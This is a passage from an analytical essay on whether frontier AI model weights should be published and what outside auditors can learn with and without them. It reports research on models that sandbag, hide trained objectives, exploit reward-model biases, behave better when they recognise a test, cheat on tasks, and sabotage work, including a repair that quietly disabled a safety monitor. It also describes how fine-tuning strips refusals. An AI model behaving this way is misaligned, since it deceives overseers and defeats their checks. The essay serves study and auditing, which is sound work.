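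The evidence has to cover both the model and the world it is released into. A release might begin by giving defenders access so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model into tools that detect attacks, while vetted safety researchers get white-box access. The public would get monitored access before any release of the weights, to show how people try to misuse the model. Thinking Machines does not treat these stages as a fixed sequence, and a release could stop at any of them. It wants the stages to move quickly so that what defenders learn is still relevant.

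Thinking Machines' own tests of the Inkling models covered weapons and hacking, a broad range of other harmful requests, and prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations also got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to find the worst they could do, an essential test for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can do the same.

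It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is similar to EleutherAI's argument for copying GPT-3, but with much better testing behind it. Neither argument applies to a model that is ahead of all the others. Also, if every developer compares its model with those already published, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

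The policy does include the question of whether society is ready, which could in principle stop such a drift. But Thinking Machines has not decided how to measure readiness, what evidence should move a model to the next stage, or what should halt it. It has promised a more detailed framework. Meanwhile, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers credits worth up to $50,000 each for safety work on open-weight models.

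In a second case, in November, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a new model that customers could at first use only through Tinker. The company intended to publish the weights a week later, after outside testers had finished their work. This order follows the policy, but setting a release date before the results are in leaves a company little time to act on bad ones.

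In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a stage closer to publication. They would keep open release for most models. For a model too dangerous to publish but clearly valuable to science, they suggest verified downloads, in which only researchers with recognised credentials receive the weights. Their precedents are dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give sensitive biomedical data to approved researchers who meet security standards. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't expose the weights.

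A verified download would solve the problem that Biderman illustrated with Baldur, where academics lost access to a model when their project with Google ended. A researcher with a copy can repeat an experiment years later without asking anyone. But verified downloads give up most of what Shevlane valued in structured access, because one careless or dishonest recipient can make the model public for good. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that a licence can do little at that stage, citing reports that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

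### Who chooses the auditors, and who checks them?

All of these arrangements require someone to decide who gets access. Advocates of public access object that a developer will prefer auditors who are easy to work with, and that researchers it turns away cannot appeal. People without access also cannot check what the auditors report.

Supporters of restricted access reply that someone other than the developer could decide on access. Shevlane suggested in 2022 that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access, or that independent civil society bodies could set the standard. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three ways of deciding how widely available a model should be. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have authority but are slow, and their thresholds are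 crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies each decision against published criteria, and they would require auditor access for all but the least capable models. A similar body could accredit the auditors, so that a company would have to accept any qualified team and could not choose a lenient one.

Published methods make auditors' work partly checkable. Charnock and colleagues cite templates for describing an evaluation thoroughly without revealing anything dangerous. A second accredited team could then repeat the evaluation, provided the developer keeps the same version of the model available after launching a newer one. This is a real check, but the public would still rely on a small group of people to correct each other. Anyone can check a cryptographic proof, but such proofs cover very little so far.

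Shevlane also questions whether publishing a model spreads power. Anyone who downloads it can use it as they like, but they gain no say in how other people use it. He compares this to selling handcuffs to the public, which does not give everyone the power to make arrests. This is a good reply to the claim that open weights are democratic. It does less to answer Biderman, because she wants to check a company's claims for herself and a download lets her do that.

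Accreditation deals better with biased auditors than with auditors who all overlook the same thing. Thinking Machines concedes that researchers learned how easily a model's refusals can be removed "only because researchers could study open weights directly". Those researchers did not need anyone's permission, and a selection committee might not have picked them. Supporters of restricted access can answer that weaker models that are already public are enough for such discoveries, and that accredited evaluators can then apply the same methods to the most capable models.

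## The case against publishing the most capable models

As long as a model's weights stay with its developer, a regulator who finds a problem can order the developer to act. People who oppose publishing the most capable models think this power matters more than anything outsiders could learn by downloading the models.

### What a regulator loses

When a product turns out to be dangerous, a regulator can order the maker to recall it, repair it or stop selling it. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, add a filter, close a customer's account, and search its logs for others who have tried the same thing. A developer that has published its weights could do very little in response to the same order. Taking down the download page doesn't affect the copies people already have, and nobody has to switch to a safer version. Anyone with a copy and some skill can remove the refusals that the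 developer trained into the model. Because people run the model on their own machines, the developer doesn't see what they do with it, so it has little to tell a regulator who asks for reports of misuse.

Even a company that publishes its models' weights can accept these arguments. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a developer should decide whether to publish a very capable model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. An earlier framework for advanced models in general dealt with medium risks by checking who the users were, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deployed it. All three measures depend on users reaching the model through the developer, so the team had to look for measures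 that a developer can take before release.

Their main answer is a stricter standard for open-weight models. They want developers to judge such a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it, and to treat a given ability as dangerous at a lower level than in a closed model. A model that is acceptable behind an API can therefore be too dangerous to publish. If a published model later turns out to be in the most dangerous category, they can only suggest that the rest of society respond.

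The largest models are expensive to run and difficult to modify, which limits who can misuse them. But Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish a version that ordinary users can download. They think one of the most durable defences is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. Even so, a user can sometimes supply the missing information when using the model, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

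Z.AI does not oppose open weights. It published the full weights of its model GLM-5.3, but only after vetted security partners had tested the model and customers had used it through an API. Tse and colleagues excluded the risk of losing control of AI from their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

### Seger and colleagues' argument

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the general case against publication three years earlier, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they thanked Biderman and Shevlane for comments. They concede at the outset that open release had so far done much more good than harm for most software and most AI. Their argument concerns a narrower class of models that perform a broad range of mental tasks at least as well as people, and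 that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

They argue that for some of these models, the risks of publication will outweigh the benefits, and that developers can provide many of the benefits in safer ways. They conclude that developers should not publish these models, "at least not initially". A model that is too dangerous to publish today may be safe to publish once people have better defences against it.

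The argument depends on whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Seger and colleagues take their method from earlier work by Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, which lists five things to consider:

- whether attackers or defenders would have got the knowledge anyway;
- whether they are able to use it;
- how many more people will work on defences once it is public;
- whether a good fix exists;
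- how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

Disclosing a bug in ordinary software is usually helpful, because attackers would probably have found it anyway and the maintainers can fix it. A flaw in a large model is harder to fix because nobody fully understands how the model works, and a fix tends to be partial. Users also have less reason to install the fix, since a software update normally improves a program for the person using it, while a safety update to a model often removes something it could do before. Someone who liked the old behaviour may keep the old version without meaning any harm.

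Seger and colleagues say that their conclusion about attackers and defenders is tentative and that the balance will vary from model to model. They are more definite about cost, estimating that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Running a model for millions of users is expensive, but an attacker might need only a few good answers, for example to find one serious weakness in a power grid's software.

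"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" grants that openness has three main benefits. It lets outsiders evaluate a model, speeds up useful research, and makes control over AI less concentrated. To allow outside evaluation without publishing the model, the paper suggests giving the weights or a research API to auditors the developer did not choose, hiring professional testers to attack models before release, releasing models in stages, and paying members of the public who report safety problems. It would pursue the other benefits through secure collaborations, access designed for particular research or products, and giving more people a say in how companies develop and govern AI.

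Of these substitutes, the ones for evaluation are fairly convincing, since an auditor with the weights can do most of what a member of the public could do with them. The ones for spreading control are much weaker, because a seat on a consultative panel is a poor replacement for a model that nobody can take away. Every substitute also needs someone to fund and maintain it, whereas releasing the weights takes only one decision by the developer. Seger and colleagues accept that the alternatives have shortcomings and that companies may not adopt them voluntarily, and they want governments to be ready to use liability law, licences and fines.

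### Anthropic's proposals and its interest in them

Anthropic is the best-known company on this side of the argument, but its position is milder than its critics sometimes suggest. In July 2026, after declining to sign the open letter, Anthropic published a reply in which Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because few of those likely to misuse a model are legitimate American businesses.

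Amodei wants governments to require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether the model reliably does what its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He would use the tests to determine whether an open model adds risk, and he mentions research, some of it Anthropic's own, that might make open weights safer. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to agree to it.

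Amodei disagrees with the letter, denying that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence takes years even if all goes well. The letter's signatories could probably concede that neither benefit is guaranteed and keep most of their position. They could not easily accept his conclusion that a model should have to pass a test before anyone publishes it.

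A single test for open and closed models would be harder for open ones to pass, even though it sounds neutral. A regulator could reasonably approve Claude Fable 5.2 as a service but refuse to let anyone publish its weights, because whoever downloaded them could remove or leave out the safeguards that separate it from Mythos, the restricted version. If the argument about removable safeguards is right, this is the correct result, though it would also benefit a company that sells closed models.

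Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the month before the letter, is more detailed. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), training the larger Olmo 3 model took about a tenth of that number of operations, so the rules wouldn't apply to a fully open research model of that size. Developers covered by the rules would have to publish test results and engage an independent evaluator, and the government could block a dangerous deployment. The financial threshold is poorly suited to published models, because the harm that people can do with a set of weights doesn't depend on how much money its developer makes.

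In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for American legislation, two of which concern who gets to examine a model. Government agencies or organisations that they license would test frontier models, and the government could block a model's commercial release or a company's internal use of it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would also have to admit evaluators who work inside the laboratory with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. The other principles deal with risk assessments and the pace of development.

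David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would benefit the companies that regulation is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that a big laboratory with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of testing and audits, but businesses now building large numbers of small custom models could not pay those costs for each one.

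Anthropic's June thresholds partly address this, since they would exempt most small models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards are left. Lawmakers would have to choose between exempting those models, which would leave a gap in the rules, and including them, which would make Sacks largely right about the cost. Testing the original model thoroughly before publication, with later customisation in mind, might avoid some of this problem.

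Sacks and others had accused Anthropic in July of using safety to defend its business. The company does have an obvious interest. It sells access to closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Kimi K3 had approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic would profit from any rule that keeps such models off the market, just as Nvidia benefits when more people run their own models. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his goal.

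The timing of Amodei's proposals has made them look more self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected in September that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that the November essay appeared less than two weeks after those shares began trading. But Amodei's proposals would also let the government stop Anthropic from training or using its own models, which would be a strange request if his only aim were to hold back competitors. Lotz also reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

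### More dangerous than what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made marginal risk the main reply to the case against publication. Marginal risk is how much open models add to the harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies already make possible. A list of harmful things someone might do with an open model does not show that publishing it is dangerous, because they might be able to do the same things with a closed model or a search engine.

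Kapoor and colleagues, who include Biderman, do not dispute the facts about control. They name the inability to withdraw a model and the difficulty of monitoring its use among five properties that set open models apart. They dispute how much harm follows. Their test has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Fake nude pictures of real people make a good example, because Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed the evidence on them in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024):

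1. Specify the threat. Someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a real person and posts it online.
2. Work out the risk that exists without open models. People could already fake pictures with editing software, and users of a closed Microsoft model made nude images of the singer Taylor Swift.
3. Examine the existing defences. Microsoft quickly fixed its model.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add. People have widely used offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make such pictures.
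5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. Nobody can fix the copies that people hold, and image generators are so cheap to train and run that there are too many potential abusers to police.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For instance, it is unclear how much abuse a developer would prevent by withholding one model if others can cheaply train a replacement.

Open image generators do add a real risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still rather crack down on the platforms that distribute the images than regulate the release of models, because they think that is easier to enforce. A high marginal risk is therefore not enough to justify keeping a model closed, since withholding it must also work. This favours publishing cheap image generators but withholding the most capable language models, which very few organisations can afford to train.

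Narayanan and Kapoor found very little evidence in 2024 that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did. One paper had warned that open models could help people make biological weapons, but the information the models gave was already on the internet, including on Wikipedia. In a later simulation by the research organisation RAND, people with access to open models did no better at planning a biological attack than people who had only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and concluded that most of it did not clearly measure how much risk open models add to what already exists from closed models and other tools.

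The test is useful, and it exposed some weak claims. But the two sides can agree that evidence is missing and still draw opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks openness has large and certain benefits can treat weak evidence of added danger as a reason to publish, while someone else can reasonably want the evidence first because publication is irreversible. Tse and colleagues, who use the test themselves, also warn that small increases in risk can compound from one release to the next. Thinking Machines' comparison with existing open models has the same weakness.

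In July 2024 the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had received the 362 comments on open weights, recommended monitoring open-weight models for new risks but not restricting them for now. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of NTIA's report, found that published weights could help universities and non-profits study bias and audit models. NTIA also thought that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the most advanced part of the industry, because few organisations had the necessary computing power.

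That was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2024, when the best open models were slightly behind the best closed ones and the most harmful answers the open models gave could be found on Wikipedia. Two years later, Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A search engine can't do this, so the old studies are little help in judging a new frontier model, although the six questions are still useful. The NTIA had recommended monitoring because its answer might change.

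### What opponents of publication accept

Most people who make this case accept the first premise of the argument for public access, that rules on AI safety need measurements that do not depend on the developer's word. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his embedded evaluators would check the company's claims. They also largely accept the second premise, that measuring safety requires access to the weights. Seger and colleagues want risk assessments to consider how someone might fine-tune a model for misuse, and would give selected auditors the weights or a research API. Tse and colleagues want audits with full access to weights and internal computations before an open release.

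Opponents of publishing the most capable models accept that auditors may need the weights, but they object to giving them to everyone. An auditor needs to be able to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them, and opponents don't want strangers to have access to those same capabilities. This objection is much weaker against publishing training data. Someone with the data would still have to train a model on it, and Seger and colleagues observe that few organisations have the computing power to train a highly capable one, even if they have everything else they need. A developer could therefore keep its weights private for safety and still let the public search most of the training data.

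## What can be learned only with a model's weights

The second premise of the argument for public access is that measuring a model's safety requires its weights. On this view, it is not enough to put thousands of questions to a closed model, as anyone with an API account and a budget can. Casper and colleagues made the technical case for this premise in 2024. Until then, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had worked mostly from inputs and outputs. Several teams have since tested the premise by hiding faults in models and asking other people to find them, and the results support some parts of it much better than others.

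### Why more questions are not enough

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000. If the failure rate is *p* and a tester sends *n* random requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 10,000 requests that is about 9.5%, so the tester will most likely see no failures. A 95% chance of seeing one takes about 300,000 requests, and someone has to check all the answers. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

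Random requests are much better for measuring a model's average behavior. If a model gives bad advice 5% of the time, a sample of 10,000 requests will usually put the figure within half a percentage point of the truth. But attackers search for a request that works and then reuse it, so a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a billion requests can happen for an attacker nearly every time. A larger random sample makes the average more precise, but the average doesn't measure this risk.

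Backdoors are an extreme case. If a hidden behaviour appears only after a certain three-token sequence, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ sequences to try. Trying them all at a million requests a second would take more than thirty years.

Testers choose requests that they think matter, and Casper and colleagues point out that this biases the results towards failures the testers already had in mind. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. In general, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions. Nobody can guarantee that a large model is safe by studying its weights either, but access to them lets testers search for failures less blindly.

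### What gradients, activations and fine-tuning add

A gradient shows how a small change to each number that goes into a calculation would affect the result, both in direction and in strength. Developers use gradients to train models. A tester who has the weights can use them to find out which changes to a request would make a forbidden answer more likely. Without gradients, the tester has to change the request, look at the answer and try again. Casper and colleagues observe that some black-box attacks are inefficient ways of estimating a gradient from many queries.

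The advantage of having a model's weights is clearest for image models, because a tester can change pixels by small amounts. Words can't be adjusted that way, so gradient attacks on language models rely on approximations, and some of the most effective attacks are still clever prompts written by people. The two methods find different failures. People write attacks that read like ordinary language, while gradient searches often produce apparent gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

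Testers can sometimes use an open model's weights to find attacks that also work on a closed model. Researchers used an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are both closed. This weakens the claim that a tester needs the weights of the model under test. Attackers can use the same method against closed models.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Without the activations, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to users who say they are liberal or conservative, and could always miss a question that would reveal a difference. With them, the auditor can use the activations to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If no probe can do this, the model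 probably has no information about the user's politics to act on, which is better evidence that it doesn't pander than any number of even-handed answers.

The opposite result is much less informative. A good language model will usually encode what users say about themselves, and detecting that information with a probe doesn't show that the information affects the answers, so the auditor would still need to test the model's behaviour.

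Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't display, sometimes after only a few examples. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports the best evidence on how much this helps an auditor, from an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means that a model conceals what it can do, so that it looks weaker than it is on a test of dangerous abilities.

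One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a trigger. One, Cedar, did badly on a wide range of tests by imitating a much weaker model. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking challenges, and its trigger was the number of spaces used to indent a description of its tools. The remaining three were harmless, but two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

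A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They had all the weights, but at first they could not fine-tune the models, so they relied mainly on reading answers and trying different prompts. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Their probes would have improved their predictions somewhat, but the double negatives caused false alarms and the team did not trust the results.

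In a second round they had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They got two out of five right, still slightly worse than chance. They did catch Cedar, whose scores jumped after training on a single correct example. They ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking challenges, where later analysis showed it would probably have worked.

Training on one correct example of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some harmless models, so a jump in scores does not prove that a model was sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs to know its full ability more than why that ability was hidden, and fine-tuning was good at revealing it. The experiment was small, and the faults were artificial. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that came to sandbag in some other way might be harder to correct.

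The premise requires that auditors be able to use all of these methods, but they don't necessarily need a copy of the weights to do so, since a sufficiently flexible research API would give them the same access.

### The hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known test of what auditors can find with different kinds of access. In the test, which Anthropic ran, one team trained a model to pursue a secret aim, and four other teams tried to discover it.

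The aim was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting flaws in how they score. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It has three stages:

1. The researchers train the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. In these documents, reward models favour such things as needless decimal places and answers that end by recommending a film.
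2. They train it to act on most of these biases but hold five back. The model came to act on those five as well, which suggests that it had picked up a general aim and not only a list of habits.
3. They question it aggressively about its aims and train it not to reveal them.

Three of Anthropic's four teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team, which had only API access, did not. It could collect odd answers, such as recipes that included chocolate where it didn't belong, but it could not search the training documents for an explanation or look inside the model for a common cause.

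The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so this experiment alone cannot prove that auditors need the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. If so, the experiment is better evidence for the third premise than for the second.

Later work has partly separated them. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic reports that both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to the agent's success.

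*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a way to read activations. One language model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data. So access to a model's internals can at least sometimes make up for missing training data.

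The original aim may also have been discoverable from outside. Marks and colleagues had the model continue a text about a strangely behaved assistant, instead of talking to it as a user would, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. At that rate, twenty attempts would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one clue. But the method requires sending the model raw text, which a developer may not allow, and in the replication it almost never worked once the model had learned to hide its aim.

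Other standard black-box methods failed on the replicated model too. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then looked inside the model and found a pattern of activity that appeared whenever it exploited one of the biases, whether it was recommending a film or urging people to vote. The same pattern appeared when the model read the planted documents, which suggests that the model linked these different habits to one source. But the pattern also appeared in response to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers don't know whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know what to look for.

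A much larger test gave weaker support for internal access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russian interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour each time.

The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write varied text openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58%. That tool and the next two best were all black-box methods. Tools that used the model's internals helped most on the easiest group of models to audit, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the investigator slightly worse on models with the more effective kind of training against confession.

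Internal access did help in particular cases. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI rules, but only when discussing specific legislation. Chat alone exposed this in one attempt out of 16, compared with eight using a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features. But two of the black-box tools exposed it in 15. The investigator was an AI agent that often had the right evidence and failed to use it, so the results partly reflect that agent's ability. A human expert or a better agent might get more out of the same tools. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that outside testing can't find hidden behaviour.

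### When a model recognises a test

Access to internals is more clearly useful when a model may behave differently because it has recognised a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if models can recognise tests and suppress bad behaviour during them, finding no failures is no longer strong evidence that a model is robust. Sometimes the model's written reasoning mentions the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a frontier model that did this so often that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on its alignment. When the text doesn't mention a test, the tester has to look at the model's activations.

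In November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge then scored, out of 10, how far the model's internal states showed that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect what it did. A score of 6 or more meant that these states were connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

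Nobody could have produced the 43% figure through an ordinary API. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the audits make it look safer than it is. If it only becomes more cautious about trick questions, the error may be small. A reader who knows only that figure can't tell how much to discount the rest of the safety report.

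Part of the answer came from outside the company within days of the release. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos, a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice tested only one task and calls the work very tentative, but prompts alone were enough to estimate the direction and size of the effect.

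Someone without a model's weights can measure what happens when a prompt mentions a test, but can't tell how often the model recognises a test that the prompt doesn't mention. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic, which has Claude's weights, translated the model's activations into text and found this recognition on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, but on under 1% of real traffic.

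An auditor who can alter activations can weaken a model's internal signal for "this is a test" and see whether the model then behaves worse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which such interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour, although the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. This is probably the best argument for the second premise, because it distinguishes a safe model from one that behaves safely only when tested.

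### Where outside measurement is enough

In her mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), professional algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil goes through the five main criticisms of black-box audits in Casper and colleagues' paper. She rejects each one as a reason to want more access.

Casper and colleagues think black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how a system treated actual people. Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor can't examine a system's parts separately or help to fix what is wrong. She agrees but thinks an auditor should only decide whether something is going wrong, and that being paid to fix problems as well would create a conflict of interest. They worry that a system could pass statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning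 remained biased. She doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests, and she considers explanations of how an algorithm "thinks" almost always nonsense.

She is right about many harms. If a hospital's software gives black patients worse care than equally sick white patients, its records can show this, and the harm is the same whatever an inspection of the weights finds. The same goes for hiring, lending and any other decision that a system makes often and that leaves a record. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see real-world behaviour that controlled tests miss, while a company's own staff have the deepest technical access.

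O'Neil's method also requires a great deal of access, but to companies' records, which they give her voluntarily or because a regulator makes them. A researcher with an API account has no such records, and for a chatbot they would consist of millions of private conversations. Her reply to Casper and colleagues is a good argument for opening usage data to auditors, but it doesn't show that an outsider can audit a model using only questions and answers.

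It also works only for harms that have already happened often enough to measure. An unreleased model has no history of use. If the worry is that it could help someone make a biological weapon, waiting for outcome data is too dangerous. And a record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model might act differently in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

Outside tests can also catch a model that does not conceal its misbehavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to conceal it. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with each of these versions and each of two harmless ones. A human auditor then read the results and classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor used transcripts, some of which included the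 model's private reasoning, but no activations.

The human was essential because the automated summaries flagged only one of the three saboteurs. In one transcript, a model was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, and its repair stopped the monitor from detecting anything. Treutlein and colleagues say that saboteurs trained to hide, or able to recognise the test, might have escaped detection. So black-box access is enough to find frequent harms and open misbehaviour. The case for deeper access rests on rare failures, concealed abilities and models that behave well only when tested.

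### Results that nobody else can check

Someone who publishes a finding about a closed model depends on the developer to keep that model available, and academics have already lost access to Baldur. Even if the model stays available, the developer may update it or change the filters around it. Other researchers who then get a different result can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the model has changed.

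Outside researchers cannot check some findings even when they are first published. In late 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced an experiment that tests whether a model can detect a concept that researchers have injected into its activations. Success might mean that models can observe their own internal states to some extent. A year later, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeated existing versions of the experiment on a wide range of models. The results were messy, and other explanations could account for much of the apparent ability.

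That doesn't settle the matter, because the models most likely to have the ability belong to the leading companies, and outsiders can't inject anything into their activations. Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with special access to show that those models are different. Until they do, people outside the companies can't confirm or refute the claim.

The hidden-objective experiment is similar. The text-continuation method worked 11.4% of the time on Anthropic's model but almost never on the Llama copy. The two had different base models and partly different training, but nobody outside Anthropic can run the original to find out which difference mattered. Anyone can download the Llama copy and its data to check the replication.

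Detailed reports from developers don't solve this. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's safety report on two models from June 2026 in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It found that some headline results depended on internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings that public APIs do not offer. It added that this is common across the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google on some matters.

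### How far findings on open models carry over

We can learn some of what we need to know about closed models from experiments on open ones. If we could learn everything this way, there would be less reason to demand the closed models' weights. The attacks that worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from an open model, and both kinds of model tend to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined six open-weight models from four families and found that all of them distinguish internally between a test and real use. For one of these, Olmo 3, the researchers could also follow the distinction through successive stages of training, because Ai2 had published a version from each.

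Numbers measured on one model carry over to others much less well. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. Someone who had studied only the Chinese models at the start of that period would have badly underestimated how often American models recognised tests. Even two versions from one developer can differ a great deal, as Fable 5.1 and 5.2 did when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

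Researchers can therefore use an open model to show that a problem exists and to develop ways to look for it. To find out how bad the problem is in a particular closed model, someone has to test that model. This supports giving at least some people deep access to closed models, and it also supports EleutherAI's original plan to study models that are already public.

### How little anyone can read in the weights

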